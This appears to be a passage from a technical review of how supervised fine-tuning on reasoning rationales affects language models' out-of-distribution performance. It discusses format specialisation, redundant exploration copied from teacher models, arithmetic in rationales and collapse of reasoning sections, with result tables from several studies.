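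Format doesn't explain every decline. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin and colleagues tracked formatting errors separately from accuracy as Llama learned the card game. The errors had levelled off by checkpoint 50, but accuracy with the changed card values kept rising until about checkpoint 140 before it began to fall, so the fall must have had another cause. The model may have overfit to the card values used in training, which are part of the solutions' content, not their layout.

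Reinforcement learning can produce similar limits. In *SATQuest* (2025), a model trained this way on logic problems in mathematical notation improved very little on equivalent problems told as stories or written in a machine-readable format. On the machine-readable problems, it tended to produce long, flawed reasoning.

### The multiple-choice questions in TabMWP

Format specialisation could also affect TabMWP's multiple-choice questions. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) describes a failure of this kind, in which the model often wrote a coherent rationale and then failed to pick a valid option. This happened in one setting of the paper's experiments, which used GSM8K and four multiple-choice datasets to test a method that deliberately makes a model forget one task while it learns another.

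A modest number of such failures would be enough to produce plain SFT's average loss on TabMWP, so format specialisation is a plausible cause.

Specialisation in GSM8K's layout is a poor explanation for the same models' other losses, however. Plain SFT also lowered LLaMA-2 70B's scores on SVAMP and MAWPS, where the answers are numbers, as in GSM8K. A model specialised in GSM8K's layout should still have given answers in the right form. Whatever caused those drops could also have affected TabMWP's numerical questions.

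### Copying the teacher's habits

A model can also learn unhelpful ways of working from correct solutions. Li and colleagues' experiment gave an early example of a misleading training loss, and they traced the result to how DeepSeek-R1-0528 explores a problem.

Researchers collected about 500,000 hard maths problems and had both DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b solve them, keeping only rationales with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned four pretrained models on each model's rationales. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek rationales and about 0.6 on the gpt-oss ones, but the gpt-oss rationales gave better results. The table shows average scores on five maths tests.

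| Base model (pretrained only) | DeepSeek rationales | gpt-oss rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliar text causes the harm, because the models did better after training on the rationales they found harder to predict. More training didn't close the gap, and neither did letting the models write longer responses.

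Li and colleagues used a language model to label the steps in 100 rationales from each teacher. DeepSeek proposed a new idea in 33.3% of its steps and gpt-oss in 22.5%. After proposing one idea, DeepSeek immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. A Qwen3-8B model trained on the DeepSeek rationales learned the same pattern and sometimes returned to ideas it had abandoned.

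To test whether the extra branches were useful, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every rationale and trained again. The deletions hurt performance more with the gpt-oss rationales, while some scores rose with the DeepSeek rationales, which suggests that much of DeepSeek's exploration was redundant.

They then filtered the DeepSeek rationales by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively".

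| DeepSeek rationales used | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, five tests | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.0 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 49.5 |
| Half with the least branching | 59.1 | 59.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 |
| Half with the most branching | 52.3 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 48.3 |
| All except the longest fifth | 46.9 | 54.5 | 38.0 | 44.4 |

The largest gain on AIME 2025 from this filter was 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B. That is about one and a half of the test's only 30 problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each. The consistency of the results is more convincing. Li and colleagues tried three cut-offs on each model, and at every cut-off, keeping the rationales with less branching raised the five-test average, while keeping those with more branching lowered it. Removing the longest rationales made both models worse, so the benefit didn't come from shorter training text.

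Exploration isn't always harmful, though. Ren and colleagues got better transfer from rationales that kept the exploration than from summaries of the same solutions. The two findings can both be true if some exploration teaches a model to check and correct its work, while constant changes of direction are unproductive.

This experiment can't by itself explain a loss on table problems. All five tests are maths tests, and the main results don't include the base models' scores. They show that training on some correct rationales works better than training on others, but not that the worse ones left a model below its starting point. The short human solutions in GSM8K and MATH also contain little of this branching exploration, so it is unlikely to have caused plain SFT's losses in 2023.

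### Strategy and arithmetic in the same text

Wang and Zhang attribute the losses on tables to the mixture of strategy and arithmetic in ordinary rationales. Training on the bead solution, for instance, teaches the model to predict 31.44, a figure specific to Tracy's order.

A program leaves that calculation to the interpreter, so the result drops out of the targets, though the weights and prices remain.

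The best evidence that the harm comes from what the rationales contain is that Wang and Zhang's abstract rationales and Gao and colleagues' placeholders both improved scores on unseen tests. But neither experiment changed only the arithmetic.

The token-level results from Li and colleagues raise a difficulty for this explanation. Even before training, Qwen3-8B predicted about 55% of the tokens in the DeepSeek rationales with a loss below 0.1. Routine calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5" had low loss, while words that change the direction of the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Another", had an average loss of about 3.5.

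A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, so by the gradient formula from the discussion of unlikely words, the gradient on that token's score has a magnitude of at most 0.10. A loss of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.03 and a gradient magnitude of 0.97. For a recent model, then, routine arithmetic contributes little to each update, and most of the training signal comes from words that determine how the solution proceeds. LLaMA-2 was much weaker at arithmetic, so it may have received larger corrections on calculated numbers in 2023.

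Rationales that contain arithmetic can also help a model handle new numbers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that adding rationales to the training data markedly improved transfer to card games with unseen values and to hands of five cards instead of four. If mixing strategy with arithmetic always made the strategy depend on the training numbers, this kind of transfer should have worsened the most.

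An example in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also goes against the explanation. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose the right theorem for an algebra problem but made arithmetic errors and gave the wrong answer. OpenThinker2-32B, a version fine-tuned to reason, got the answer right but broke a formatting instruction by using capital letters. One example proves little, but here the training left the strategy intact, improved the arithmetic and made the model worse at following instructions.

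### Fine-tuning without rationales

Many arguments about rationale fine-tuning lack a simple control, which is to fine-tune the same model on the same problems without rationales.

Leaving out rationales can do a different kind of damage to a model that already reasons before it answers. These models write their reasoning in a marked section before replying to the user. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four such models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response had an explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning section.

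They then measured how often the models still wrote a complete reasoning section. The table shows results at the end of training, using each model's default format for examples without reasoning. The chemistry questions are in-domain, and GSM8K is out-of-distribution.

| Model | Complete reasoning, chemistry | Complete reasoning, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% |
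| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 58% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | 45% |

Three of the models stopped reasoning on chemistry questions altogether, but their chemistry scores kept improving, so a developer who checked only the answers would not have noticed.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy ended at 80%. It answered 98% of problems correctly when it wrote a complete reasoning section, which it did 60% of the time. If $q$ is its accuracy on the rest,

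$$0.80 \approx 0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40 \times q$$

so $q$ is about 0.53. The model could still reason well but did so less often. The gap between 98% and 53% may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because the problems on which it failed to produce a complete section could have been harder.

The chemistry responses included explanations, so this does not test training on answers alone. The models learned to put their explanation in the reply and skip the reasoning section, which makes this another case of format specialisation. Small formatting choices had large effects. Llama-R1-8B's training examples had no reasoning section by default. When Twist and colleagues added an empty one, the model kept complete reasoning on 71% of chemistry questions and all of the GSM8K problems. Qwen3-8B did better with the section left out.

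One of the two remedies they tried was to keep the empty section in the training text but exclude it from the loss, so that the model was not trained to leave it empty. This preserved much more of the reasoning in Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, although Llama-R1-8B's GSM8K accuracy still dropped.

The other remedy was to fill the reasoning section with rationales written by GPT-5-mini, which was given both the question and the answer. After training on these, Llama-R1-8B wrote complete reasoning almost every time. Olmo-3-7B did so on only 22% of GSM8K problems, less than half its rate after training with no reasoning section. Most of its incomplete rationales stopped before the length limit, so the limit wasn't the main problem. Adding rationales prevented the collapse in some models but made it worse in another.

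Kirouane and Petrocheilos also compared training with and without the ordinary replies in their Greek data. The Alibaba model scored 77.2 before this training. Six versions trained only on rationales averaged 73.6, while nine also trained on ordinary replies averaged 66.7. When both kinds of data were mixed in a single pass, the model left its reasoning section empty on 23.6% of questions that called for reasoning. The ordinary replies appear to have done more harm than the rationales in the Alibaba model, although the versions also differed in other aspects of their training data. For OpenAI's model, with one run of each kind, the version trained only on rationales scored lower.

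The table experiments by Lei and colleagues and Stoisser and colleagues have the cleanest controls, and they allow four comparisons between training with and without rationales. On unseen table tests, the models trained with rationales scored at least ten points higher in two comparisons and about the same in the other two, where both fine-tuned models scored below the base model.

On this evidence, including rationales is usually no worse than leaving them out, and sometimes much better. The ToRA paper doesn't include a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned on the GSM8K and MATH answers alone, so its results can't separate the effect of imitating rationales from the effect of fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems.
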